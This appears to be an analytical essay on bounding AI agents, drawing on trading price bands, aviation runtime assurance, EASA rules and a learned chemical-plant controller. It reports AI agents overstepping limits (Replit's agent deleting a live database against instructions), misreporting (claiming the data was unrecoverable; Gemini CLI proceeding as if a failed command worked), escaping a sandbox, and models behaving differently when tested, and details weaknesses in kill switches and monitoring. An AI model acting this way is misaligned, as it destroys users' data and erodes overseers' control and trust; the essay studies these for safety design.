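US price bands apply the same idea to shares. According to the LULD ("limit up/limit down") Operating Committee, which runs the bands for the exchanges, each share has a reference price, the average of its trades over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share that closed above $3 the day before, the band extends 5% either side of that price. If the reference price is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the band doubles to between $90 and $110.

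Suppose heavy selling pushes the lowest offer down to $95. The share enters a limit state, in which people can still trade at $95 but no lower. If buyers take everything on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and may extend the pause by another five.

The software can interrupt a fall without identifying whether bad news, a mistyped order or a faulty algorithm caused it. It will sometimes interrupt a fall that was justified, but the interruption is short and usually does little harm. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) records 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states.

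The bands limit how fast a price can move but not how far, because the reference price follows the market. A share that fell steadily from $100 by 50 cents a minute could lose $20 in 40 minutes without touching its lower band.

Limits also have to suit their setting. US exchanges are about to trade shares through the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves separate price bands for those hours, which should start on 6 December 2026. For most shares, the bands will sit 20% beyond the evening's prices, with no automatic trading pause. The exchanges will collect evidence on overnight trading before they propose permanent limits. Users often move AI agents into new settings without any such trial period.

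### A simple guard for a complex controller

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) sets out a general design for using a component that nobody can verify. Sha explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A short check then goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program does the job, so the final list is correct however bad the fast program is.

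A flight controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's *Simplex architecture* guards a complex controller with a simple checker and a trusted fallback. The checker instead predicts the state the aircraft would be in after a command, and rejects the command if that state might be unstable. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software was new and complex, while its backup used control laws from the much older Boeing 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within the region where the backup can keep it stable.

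Aerospace engineers call this family of designs *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one such system saved a student pilot, the untrusted controller in this case, in May 2016. The pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

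The guard has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues separate the *allowed set*, which contains every state that breaks no rule at present, from the smaller *safe set*. A state belongs to the safe set only if the system can stay there from then on. If *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t* and *S* is the safe set, then

if *x*(*t*₀) is in *S*, then *x*(*t*) is in *S* for every later time *t*.

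Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, so it is in the allowed set, but it is not in the safe set because it can't stop in time. Even with good brakes it would need about 400 feet to stop, so a guard that steps in any closer to the wall than that can't prevent the crash.

This approach appeals to anyone who deploys AI because the proof covers only the guard and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when the controller changes. An AI company replaces its models every few months, so this would remove one of the worst obstacles to verifying an agent. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and they warn that the guarantee fails if the real system differs too much from the engineers' model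 of it.

The design depends on four conditions:

1. Engineers can write down the safe region.
2. The guard can measure the state of the system.
3. A safe fallback exists.
4. There is time to reach it.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the guard. In an aircraft this mostly means keeping the two pieces of software apart, but when an agent has access to a computer, it means keeping the guard's code, settings and passwords out of the agent's reach, even if the agent looks for them.

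### The four conditions applied

| System | Safe region written down? | State measurable? | Safe fallback? | Time to reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes, as limits on angle, speed and height | Usually, but sensors can fail | Yes, a simpler controller or a set recovery manoeuvre | Usually, though very little near the ground |
| Trading program | Yes, as limits on price, order size and total exposure | Yes, if the guard sees every account | Partly: the firm can cancel open orders but still owns what it bought | Only if the checks are automatic |
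| Agent with a spending limit | Yes for the amount, no for whether the purchase is wise | Yes, if all payments pass one point | Yes, refuse the payment | Yes, the check comes before the money moves |
| Agent changing production software (the live version that customers use) | Partly: forbidden commands, but not every harmful change | Partly: tests and monitoring miss some faults | Often, an earlier version or a backup | Sometimes, but a deletion takes seconds |
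| Agent writing to people for someone | Barely: approved recipients and a cap on numbers | No, the effect is in the reader's mind | Only before sending | Only if someone builds in a delay |

The first condition fails most seriously for the agent that writes to people. The agent's safe region would have to exclude messages that mislead the reader or reveal confidential information, and nobody can write a formula for that because it depends on who reads the message and what they already know. Another model could judge each message, but it would be a second unverified component where the design requires a simple one.

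Engineers are extending the design to tasks more like an agent's. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. These goals resemble an agent's more than an airspeed limit does, but each is still defined by a number or a location on a map.

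An aircraft maker is supposed to know the stall angle before the first passengers board, but AI companies may also discover the limits of safe operation only after a model has exceeded them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited use inside the company, and that existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI reasonably paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

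Measurement can fail even when the safe region is clear. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. Without a reliable speed reading, the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without stall protection, just when the crew was most confused. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

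A coding agent can lose track of what is on a disk in a similar way. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, described asking Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. In Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. By Gupta's account, each file the agent moved overwrote the one before. Checking that the folder existed would have helped, and so would a backup. A list of forbidden commands would not have, since moving files is routine.

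Stopping is often a poor fallback in software. When Knight Capital finally stopped its faulty program, meelod notes, it still held billions of dollars in positions it had never wanted. An incident report from OpenAI describes a smaller example in its own computing system. A circuit breaker paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to models, but other automatic systems kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the circuit breaker was released, all of these changes ran at once and took many of the computers out of service. The disruption lasted about half an hour. Stock exchanges handle the orders that build up during a pause by holding an auction before normal trading resumes. Someone who pauses an agent needs an equivalent, such as making it check the current state of the world before it continues.

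Engineers who don't know exactly where the fallback will work can draw the safe region smaller than it really is. This reduces performance, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) says of guards that rely on rough approximations. For an agent, it would mean refusing many harmless actions or sending them to a person for approval, and users who tire of this will probably loosen the limits.

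### What companies build instead of walls

*Permissions* determine what an agent can reach. meelod suggests separating what a system may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval, and what it may not do. For example, a coding agent could propose any change and prepare it on a copy, but release it only after a person approves it. The agent would have no way to delete the backups.

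Telling an agent not to do something does not remove its permission to do it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without his approval. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

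Models follow instructions like Lemkin's much of the time. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, plain rules made the models much less likely to reach outside the sandbox. But an instruction is not part of an envelope, because it works only if the model obeys it. Replit's separation of the databases would hold even if the model ignored its instructions, provided the agent had no password for the live database.

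A *sandbox* goes further and closes off the agent's whole environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) relies on sandboxes during research, then on testing and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model. This order makes sense because a sealed agent can't do tasks that need outside access, such as booking travel. Sandboxes can also leak. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot.

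*Spending caps* are probably the most dependable substitute, because money is easy to count. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, gives a second-hand account of four research agents that ran for eleven days. Two of them were passing messages back and forth in a loop, but every automatic health check passed, and the owner found out from a bill for $47,000. A cap of $500 a day would have stopped the agents on the first day, even if nobody understood what they were doing. The cap has to cover total spending, because an agent with only a $50 limit per purchase can spend $50,000 in a thousand purchases.

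*Reversible actions* give people time to catch an agent's mistakes and a way to undo them, both of which are often missing when an agent works in software. A mail system can hold each message for half an hour before sending it, and a database can mark records as deleted but keep them for a month. The delay is a problem when the user wants a quick reply, and a backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too.

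A *halt order* stops the agent itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains the mechanism. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

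The system also *fails closed*, which means if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs get no more output until it is working again. This is good design but easy to get wrong. In the simplest of Hemingway's test programs, the agent checks an outside stop signal before each step and carries on if the signal is missing. For real use, Hemingway recommends that the agent stop if the signal is missing.

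Control Room's 35 seconds is fast for a person, but Hemingway's simulated agent makes five paid calls a second, so it would make 175 more before it stopped. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or program has decided to stop the job, and the September incident suggests that most of the delay can come before then. The alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached the chatbot, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

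Control Room also covers research jobs. OpenAI runs its public products on a separate set-up, which according to 凤凰网 has its own way to take models offline. Other developers may have less control. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run in many data centres and that a company may not control every centre. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot stop.

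### Trading had no physical limits either

Share trading is limited by rules that people wrote and software applies, such as price bands, position limits and brokers' checks, rather than by physical barriers. Exchanges and regulators were able to build limits like these for trading, so companies and regulators should be able to build them for agents.

This objection is largely right. Software can have dependable limits too, and some of trading's limits carry over directly, as the spending cap shows.

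The institutional limits worked because orders come in a standard form, so a program can compare each one with a limit in a tiny fraction of a second. Every order also has to pass through a small number of checkpoints, and regulators could force all of them to apply the same rule. During the Flash Crash, before regulators had done so, one market paused while prices kept falling in others.

An agent may act through many more channels, including a browser, an email account, a command line and thousands of connected apps, each with its own rules. A company can and should route all of these actions through one gate that it controls, but the information available at the gate will vary widely. It can include the amount of a payment and the address on an email, but when the agent clicks a button on a website, the gate may record the click without any indication of what the button does. The case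 for building limits is therefore strongest where all actions of one kind pass through a single point and their danger is visible there. Spending, deletion and access to private files come close to meeting both conditions, unlike persuasion and advice.

### Harm that stays within the limits

Suppose an agent summarises a patient's records for a doctor and leaves out an allergy. It has opened only permitted files, spent nothing and deleted nothing, so it has not exceeded any limit. A company could halt the agent in a second if it knew about the omission, but it may not find out until the patient reacts to a drug. Tighter permissions would not have prevented this, because the agent had to read the records and write the summary to do its job.

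Physical limits did not always keep industrial accidents small. In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction. The relief valve opened and relieved the pressure in the tank, but the flare that should have burned the gas was out of service. Some 40 tonnes of poisonous gas escaped over the city, and thousands of people died. A limit protects whatever its designers had in mind, and it can leave other people unprotected. A spending cap, for example, protects the user's bank balance but does not stop an agent from emailing someone a false accusation, because the email costs nothing to send.

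An agent can also cause harm outside its envelope through another system. meelod warns of rollback plans that stop the model but not the actions it has already triggered. Suppose an agent replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, and a separate program pays the supplier's invoices that night. The next morning the company can halt the agent and restore the old details in seconds, but the money is gone. To prevent that, whoever stops the agent also needs a list of the systems that act on its output and the authority to freeze them.

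## How are these industries admitting learned systems?

Aviation, process control and trading built their safeguards around machines that followed written rules. All three now have to decide how to handle *learned systems*, which get their behaviour from training on data. Their regulators and engineers know what the old safeguards can and can't do, so their choices are the most direct test available of whether those safeguards extend to AI.

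Most of these learned systems are much narrower than an AI agent. An industry that is cautious about them would probably be even more cautious about agents, but one that accepts a learned valve controller might not accept an agent.

### Aviation's levels of authority

EASA, the regulator that declined to let airlines fly with one pilot at the controls, classifies AI by how much authority people give it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog summary of the agency's latest concept paper, explains the finer divisions.

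| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Make every decision, without dealing with the AI directly |
| 1 | Helps a person take in information (1A) or choose an action (1B) | Make every decision |
| 2 | Takes some decisions and actions automatically, to help with a person's goal (2A) or as a teammate with a shared goal (2B) | Oversee the AI and can override it at any moment |
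| 3 | Has full authority to decide and act | Step in from a distance when alerted (3A), or take no part (3B) |

EASA's concept papers set out what it expects to ask for, before any binding rule exists. The first, in December 2021, covered Level 1, and the second, in March 2024, added Level 2. A proposed third issue, released for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds Level 3, which includes operations where the human user is absent. It also adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score.

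The binding rules are still being drafted. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and expects it to keep safety at the current level. It covers only Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA would later extend it to reinforcement learning and generative AI, the kind used in today's agents. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, but in September EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

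EASA described two deliberate limits in the proposal in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press. At first, EASA would cap how serious the consequences of an AI system's failure could be. It would also forbid safety-related systems from learning in service. The maker would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented change process. AI companies could adopt the second limit without new technology by keeping a model fixed until they had assessed its replacement.

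EASA (2026) told the directors of civil aviation of Asia and the Pacific that a learned system's behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Flow-down is the chain from hazard to requirement to code, and EASA relies on it. Instead of flow-down, EASA wants evidence for learned behaviour about the quality of the training data, how the model handles unfamiliar cases, and how it performs in service.

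EASA also told the directors that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An applicant has to explain how the person will receive alerts, override the system and recover from a failure, and whether someone could realistically do this when things go wrong. A company can't make up for missing evidence about the model by promising that somebody will approve the model's actions.

EASA might not require approval of a tool if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This is more encouraging for some uses of AI agents. For example, an agent that writes code for a proof checker to examine would come close to meeting this condition, at least for the code.

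### Could an agent declare an operating domain?

Inspectors can't trace learned behaviour back to requirements, so they have to rely more on the operating domain, meaning the conditions the system's maker has declared and tested. mefby reports that EASA calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability. An inspector who can't find the rule that produced an output can at least check that the system was working within its domain.

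The maker has to declare the system's task, the decisions it may influence, the limits of its use and the uses it is not meant for. The training and test data have to represent the declared conditions of use, and the evidence has to cover abnormal and borderline cases as well as normal ones. After approval, somebody has to watch for signs that real conditions have drifted from the declared ones.

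Defining the domain is hard even for a narrow system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method because EASA made the concept central without telling developers how to apply it. EASA's 2024 concept paper uses visual landing guidance as an example. The maker of such a system might at least declare conditions that can be measured, such as paved runways, daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of distances.

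A company could declare that its general-purpose agent is meant for any task a user can describe, but it would then need evidence covering every such task. It could instead declare a narrower use, such as sending refund requests of up to $200, in English, to 50 named shops. Testers could sample those requests, and a simple program could check the amount and the shop in each one.

Other boundaries of this domain would be harder to enforce. Suppose a shop accuses the customer of fraud and says it will call the police. The subject is now a criminal accusation, but the shop, the language and the amount stay the same. An instrument shows when an aircraft leaves its declared altitude range, but an agent's user may learn that the subject has changed only by reading the messages.

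EASA's concept paper seems to favour the narrow declaration. By mefby's account, it covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts and excludes artificial general intelligence, which EASA cannot certify at present. It allows ready-made language models, but strictly limits how critical their function can be. A general-purpose agent falls between job-specific AI and artificial general intelligence, since it already exists but has no specific job. A company would most likely get approval by using the model as a component in a product with one declared job.

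### A neural network with a list of its mistakes

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center have found a way to use a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance, where a wrong answer could kill people (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). A collision avoidance system tells a pilot how to steer clear of another aircraft. The present system gives many false alerts. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up the best advice in a table that engineers compute in advance, but the full table needs hundreds of gigabytes, and a current flight computer may have only half a gigabyte of memory.

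A neural network can learn most of the table and takes up far less space, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. The remedy has three steps:

1. Engineers train the network on the table.
2. They run it on every entry and store the correct advice for each one it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table.
3. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

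In the best designs, the network got at least 97% of entries right, and the small table corrected the rest. Together they were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. Even a poor network would be safe in this arrangement, but it would need a larger table of corrections.

The guarantee covers every point in the table, but aircraft also fly between those points. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions instead of single points. Christensen and colleagues also used simplified, open-source versions of the system. In the horizontal version, both aircraft fly at a fixed speed, and the full tables used in real operations are up to 10,000 times larger.

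Sha's Simplex design only has to recognise a dangerous command. This method goes further, because engineers know the right answer for every entry before they train the network, which serves only to store those answers in less memory. People want an AI agent mainly for tasks where nobody has written down the answers, so no one could compile the list of its mistakes.

Learned systems without such a device have not got as far. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted machine learning into aviation's ordinary assurance process only up to Level C, the middle of its five levels, and only for selected uses such as reading runway signs. The standard methods are not enough for more critical functions.

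### Two valves at Yokkaichi

Process control has gone further, and a learned system now works directly on a running chemical plant. A reinforcement-learning program controlled part of a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Its supplier, the automation company Yokogawa, announced the result jointly with the plant's owner, JSR (Yokogawa, 2022).

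The program had the narrow job of setting two valves on a distillation column, which separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Doing this well means keeping the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, and a shower of rain can upset the balance. Experienced operators had set the valves by hand before the program took over, because conventional controllers had failed at the task.

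The 35 days came at the end of an 18-month project. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and let the program learn on it. They then checked its decisions against past operating records, including how it would have responded to problems. Operators typed the program's suggested settings into the control system themselves, and experienced staff judged whether the suggestions made sense. The company connected the program to the valves only after these steps.

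The program ran inside the plant's existing control system, with its interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold), and all the other conventional safeguards, including the emergency shut-off and fire protection, remained in place. The companies also planned what to do if the program malfunctioned. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explained that they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation. Some operators phoned during the trial to ask whether they could do so, because the program was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of.

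JSR sold the business to ENEOS Corporation in April 2022. The business, renamed ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the program in March 2023 after almost a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the program had used 40% less steam than manual control, with no problems, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. By October 2025, Yokogawa had several such programs running together at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). They remove acidic gases from natural gas and use the plant's existing safety functions. In the first results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but the detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa calls these programs AI agents, though each was trained for one process and could not do unrelated tasks.

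All of this comes from the companies that sell or use the product, and firms rarely publicize failed trials. The accounts also differ on whether the model changed. According to the 2023 statement, the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, which proved its robustness. According to the later interview, a new version of the model began work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. These may be different shutdowns.

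Even if every detail is right, the trial itself proves little about rare failures. By the 3/*n* rule, 840 hours without a failure are compatible with one failure every 280 hours. A year of about 8,000 hours would lower that to one every 2,700 hours, or about every 16 weeks. No plant could accept an explosion every 16 weeks. But suppose the program did fail that often and each failure pushed the column towards danger. If the shutdown system and the relief valve behind it each fail 1 time in 100, as in the earlier example, the accident rate is

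1/2,700 per hour × 0.01 × 0.01 = about 1 in 27 million hours

or one accident in roughly 3,000 years. The other layers turn weak evidence about the learned controller into a tolerable risk for the plant, provided that they fail independently of it. That is plausible at Yokkaichi, because a program that only sets two valves has no obvious way of interfering with the shutdown system. It would be much less plausible for an agent with access to the plant's computers.

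### Where governments would keep language models

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published voluntary advice on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. It concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

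This warning is strong, but "almost certainly" leaves room for exceptions, and the sentence concerns safety decisions, not every use of AI in a plant. For ordinary control, the agencies advise owners to limit what AI does without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also want owners to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for when to do so. Yokkaichi has such a fallback, but it gives AI more freedom than the agencies advise, because its operators watch the program without approving each valve movement.

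CISA and its partners say that predictive models trained on sensor data usually work close to the equipment, for example to detect a fault in a pump. Language models and AI agents mostly work in the company's business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer arrangements in which the plant sends data out without giving the AI lasting access to the plant. A language model behind such a one-way connection can't open a valve, though it can still give a manager bad advice.

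### Agents on the trading floor

Trading firms handed individual decisions to software long ago but have been slower to let AI agents trade. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly.

The US market access rule doesn't require firms to hold back in this way. In principle, its automatic checks already cover orders from AI agents, but Breeden doubts that existing rules are sufficient. She said the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. The second point is not new to traders, who stopped approving every order years ago. She is more worried about what many agents might do together.

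If agents respond alike to the same event, they could all buy or sell at once, which economists call *herding*. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that may sell up to $50 million of shares in an hour, and bad news leads every agent to sell the full amount. The orders pass every broker's check because no firm has exceeded its limit, but the market has to absorb $5 billion of sales, more than the $4.1 billion order that preceded the Flash Crash. Older algorithms could herd too, but agents may do so more often if many firms build them on the same few models. This is a reasonable fear because the models share errors, although nobody has yet shown it in a real market.

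Breeden described Project Logos, in which the Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The project puts agents built on language models in a simulated market to find out which design features make them herd. She reported no results. The method could be very useful, since researchers can change one feature at a time and let the simulated market crash without hurting anyone. But a model may trade differently if it detects that the market is simulated, and Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently when tested.

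She also asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing market-wide halts would do part of this. A switch that stopped only AI agents would let other trading continue, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, and firms might not label them correctly.

Agents have advanced faster outside the regulated markets. In June, Breeden said consumers mainly took recommendations from AI agents and made the purchases themselves. By September, OpenAI's dots could make a purchase once the user approved it. Trading firms still mostly keep agents away from trades, even though they have professional risk managers and a broker's automatic checks on every order, while a household that connects an agent to its email has neither of these safeguards.

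### Does the last line of defence stay conventional?

These cases suggest that industries admit learned systems where conventional safeguards limit them, but keep them out of the last line of defence. The evidence fits the first half of this claim well. The Yokkaichi program has a separate shutdown system behind it, the collision-avoidance network has its table of corrections, and any agent that does trade will be subject to the same brokers' checks and market halts as other software.

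The second half fits less well. Collision avoidance is close to a last line of defence, since it matters most when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, and Christensen and colleagues are willing to use a neural network for it. CISA and its partners mention that some local controllers already run small trained models for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state. mefby reports that at Level 3B, where no person is involved, EASA would have an independent system do the monitoring that a human would otherwise do. EASA will have to decide whether that system can be a learned one too.

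The absence of learned systems from most shutdown equipment is also weaker evidence of distrust than it looks. A relief valve needs only a spring, and a trip only compares one reading with one limit, so even a perfectly reliable neural network would add little to either. Engineers at Yokkaichi used learning where conventional control had failed and left the rest alone, as they would have with any expensive new tool.

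Engineers seem to accept a learned system when something they already trust can detect a dangerous output and overrule it in time. This explains why a network is allowed to give collision advice, which the table of corrections can overrule, and why the agencies resist using language models in safety decisions, where an invented but plausible answer may look like a correct one. Only some of an AI agent's tasks meet this condition. A payment limit can detect and block an excessive payment, but no conventional device can detect a misleading summary.

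Few cases support the rule, and some are stronger evidence than others. EASA's binding rules are still a proposal, the CISA advice is voluntary, and Christensen and colleagues tested simplified systems on the ground. Only the Yokogawa programs show how a company used a learned system in daily operation.

### Is the caution temporary, and what does it cost?

Some of the limits are probably temporary and may soon be relaxed. Each of EASA's concept papers has allowed for more automation than the one before, and EASA has already applied the first two to real certification projects through special conditions. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the present consolidation phase from 2024 to 2027 and follows it with a phase called "pushing barriers".

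It is unclear how soon EASA will approve learned systems. Andrew Mitchell, who runs training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expected to approve no Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035 and no Level 3B systems until 2050. EASA's own statements in the same article do not include these dates. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go even slower. It objects to giving AI even limited authority over safety and insists that people remain the only decision-makers. Pilots have jobs at stake, as flight engineers did in 1981, but the association is right to demand that investigators be able to examine an AI's decisions after a failure.

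The expansion so far has removed some restrictions and kept others. The latest concept paper would allow operations with no human present, but would still require a declared operating domain and evidence that the system works within it. If this pattern continues, limits on authority will loosen, but systems will still need a defined job. That would benefit narrow learned systems much more than general-purpose agents.

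Caution can also lead to deaths. EASA told the Kuala Lumpur conference that some uses of AI bring a demonstrable safety benefit that conventional methods could not achieve. In collision avoidance, for example, if a neural network is the only practical way to fit the better system into existing aircraft, refusing the network leaves pilots with an older system that distracts them with false alerts. Regulators have a reason to be more cautious than safety alone requires, because they will hear about every accident that an approved system causes but may never hear about those that a rejected system would have prevented.

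EASA has begun to respond with a "net safety benefit" idea in its latest concept paper. As mefby describes it, a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for assurance one level less strict than normal. The concession would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a fixed minimum. Makers could also gather evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real work.

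AI companies could make the same argument for agents, and for some tasks it may be right, since tired employees also forget an allergy or pay the wrong supplier. But to show a net benefit, a company needs to know how often the people now doing the work make mistakes. Aviation publishes its accident rate per million departures, while few offices know even roughly how many misleading emails their staff send.

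## Do the findings about human supervisors carry over?

Psychologists' findings about how people supervise automation seem more likely to hold for AI agents than anything else learned in trading, aviation and process control. An AI agent and an autopilot have little in common as machines, but people supervise both, and the findings about attention, memory and practice describe the person more than the machine.

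The findings about attention do seem to carry over, and researchers can now compare the older work with measurements of people approving an agent's actions. The evidence about skill loss among people who use agents is still mostly argument. Supervising an agent is also a different job from a pilot's, easier in one important way and harder in several others.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Designers tend to see the operator as the unreliable part of the system, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. This removes the easy work and leaves the operator with the hard jobs of noticing when the automatic system goes wrong and taking over.

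Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a controller may have become a beginner again. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Something is probably already wrong with the plant by then, so the job requires more skill than usual.

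Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect abnormal readings, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even a fully attentive operator has no good way to tell which of those decisions to reject.

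These problems get worse as the automation improves, because operators get less practice. They may also take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills.

Air France Flight 447, the A330 whose speed sensors iced over in 2009, shows how little time a supervisor may have. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, found that the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. Neither copilot had received high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. Within a minute, one of them had steered the aircraft out of the range in which it could fly safely. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither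 copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings failed. Safety planners had assumed that any crew would keep the aircraft under control and quickly find the right procedure. Fading skill does not fully explain the accident, because nobody had taught the copilots to handle this situation, and the investigators also criticised the cockpit displays.

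### What pilots forget

Some skills fade much faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. They flew partly on autopilot, partly by hand with computer guidance, and partly by hand using only the basic instruments. They also had to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next. The researchers then switched off the automatic fault warnings and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and heading indicator, and false speed readings.

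The pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they approached the airport area using only basic instruments, they strayed from just 1 of 48 assigned courses, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. They made more errors in speed and height, but the researchers judged their handling skills mostly intact.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Only one navigated without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When the speed readings were false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

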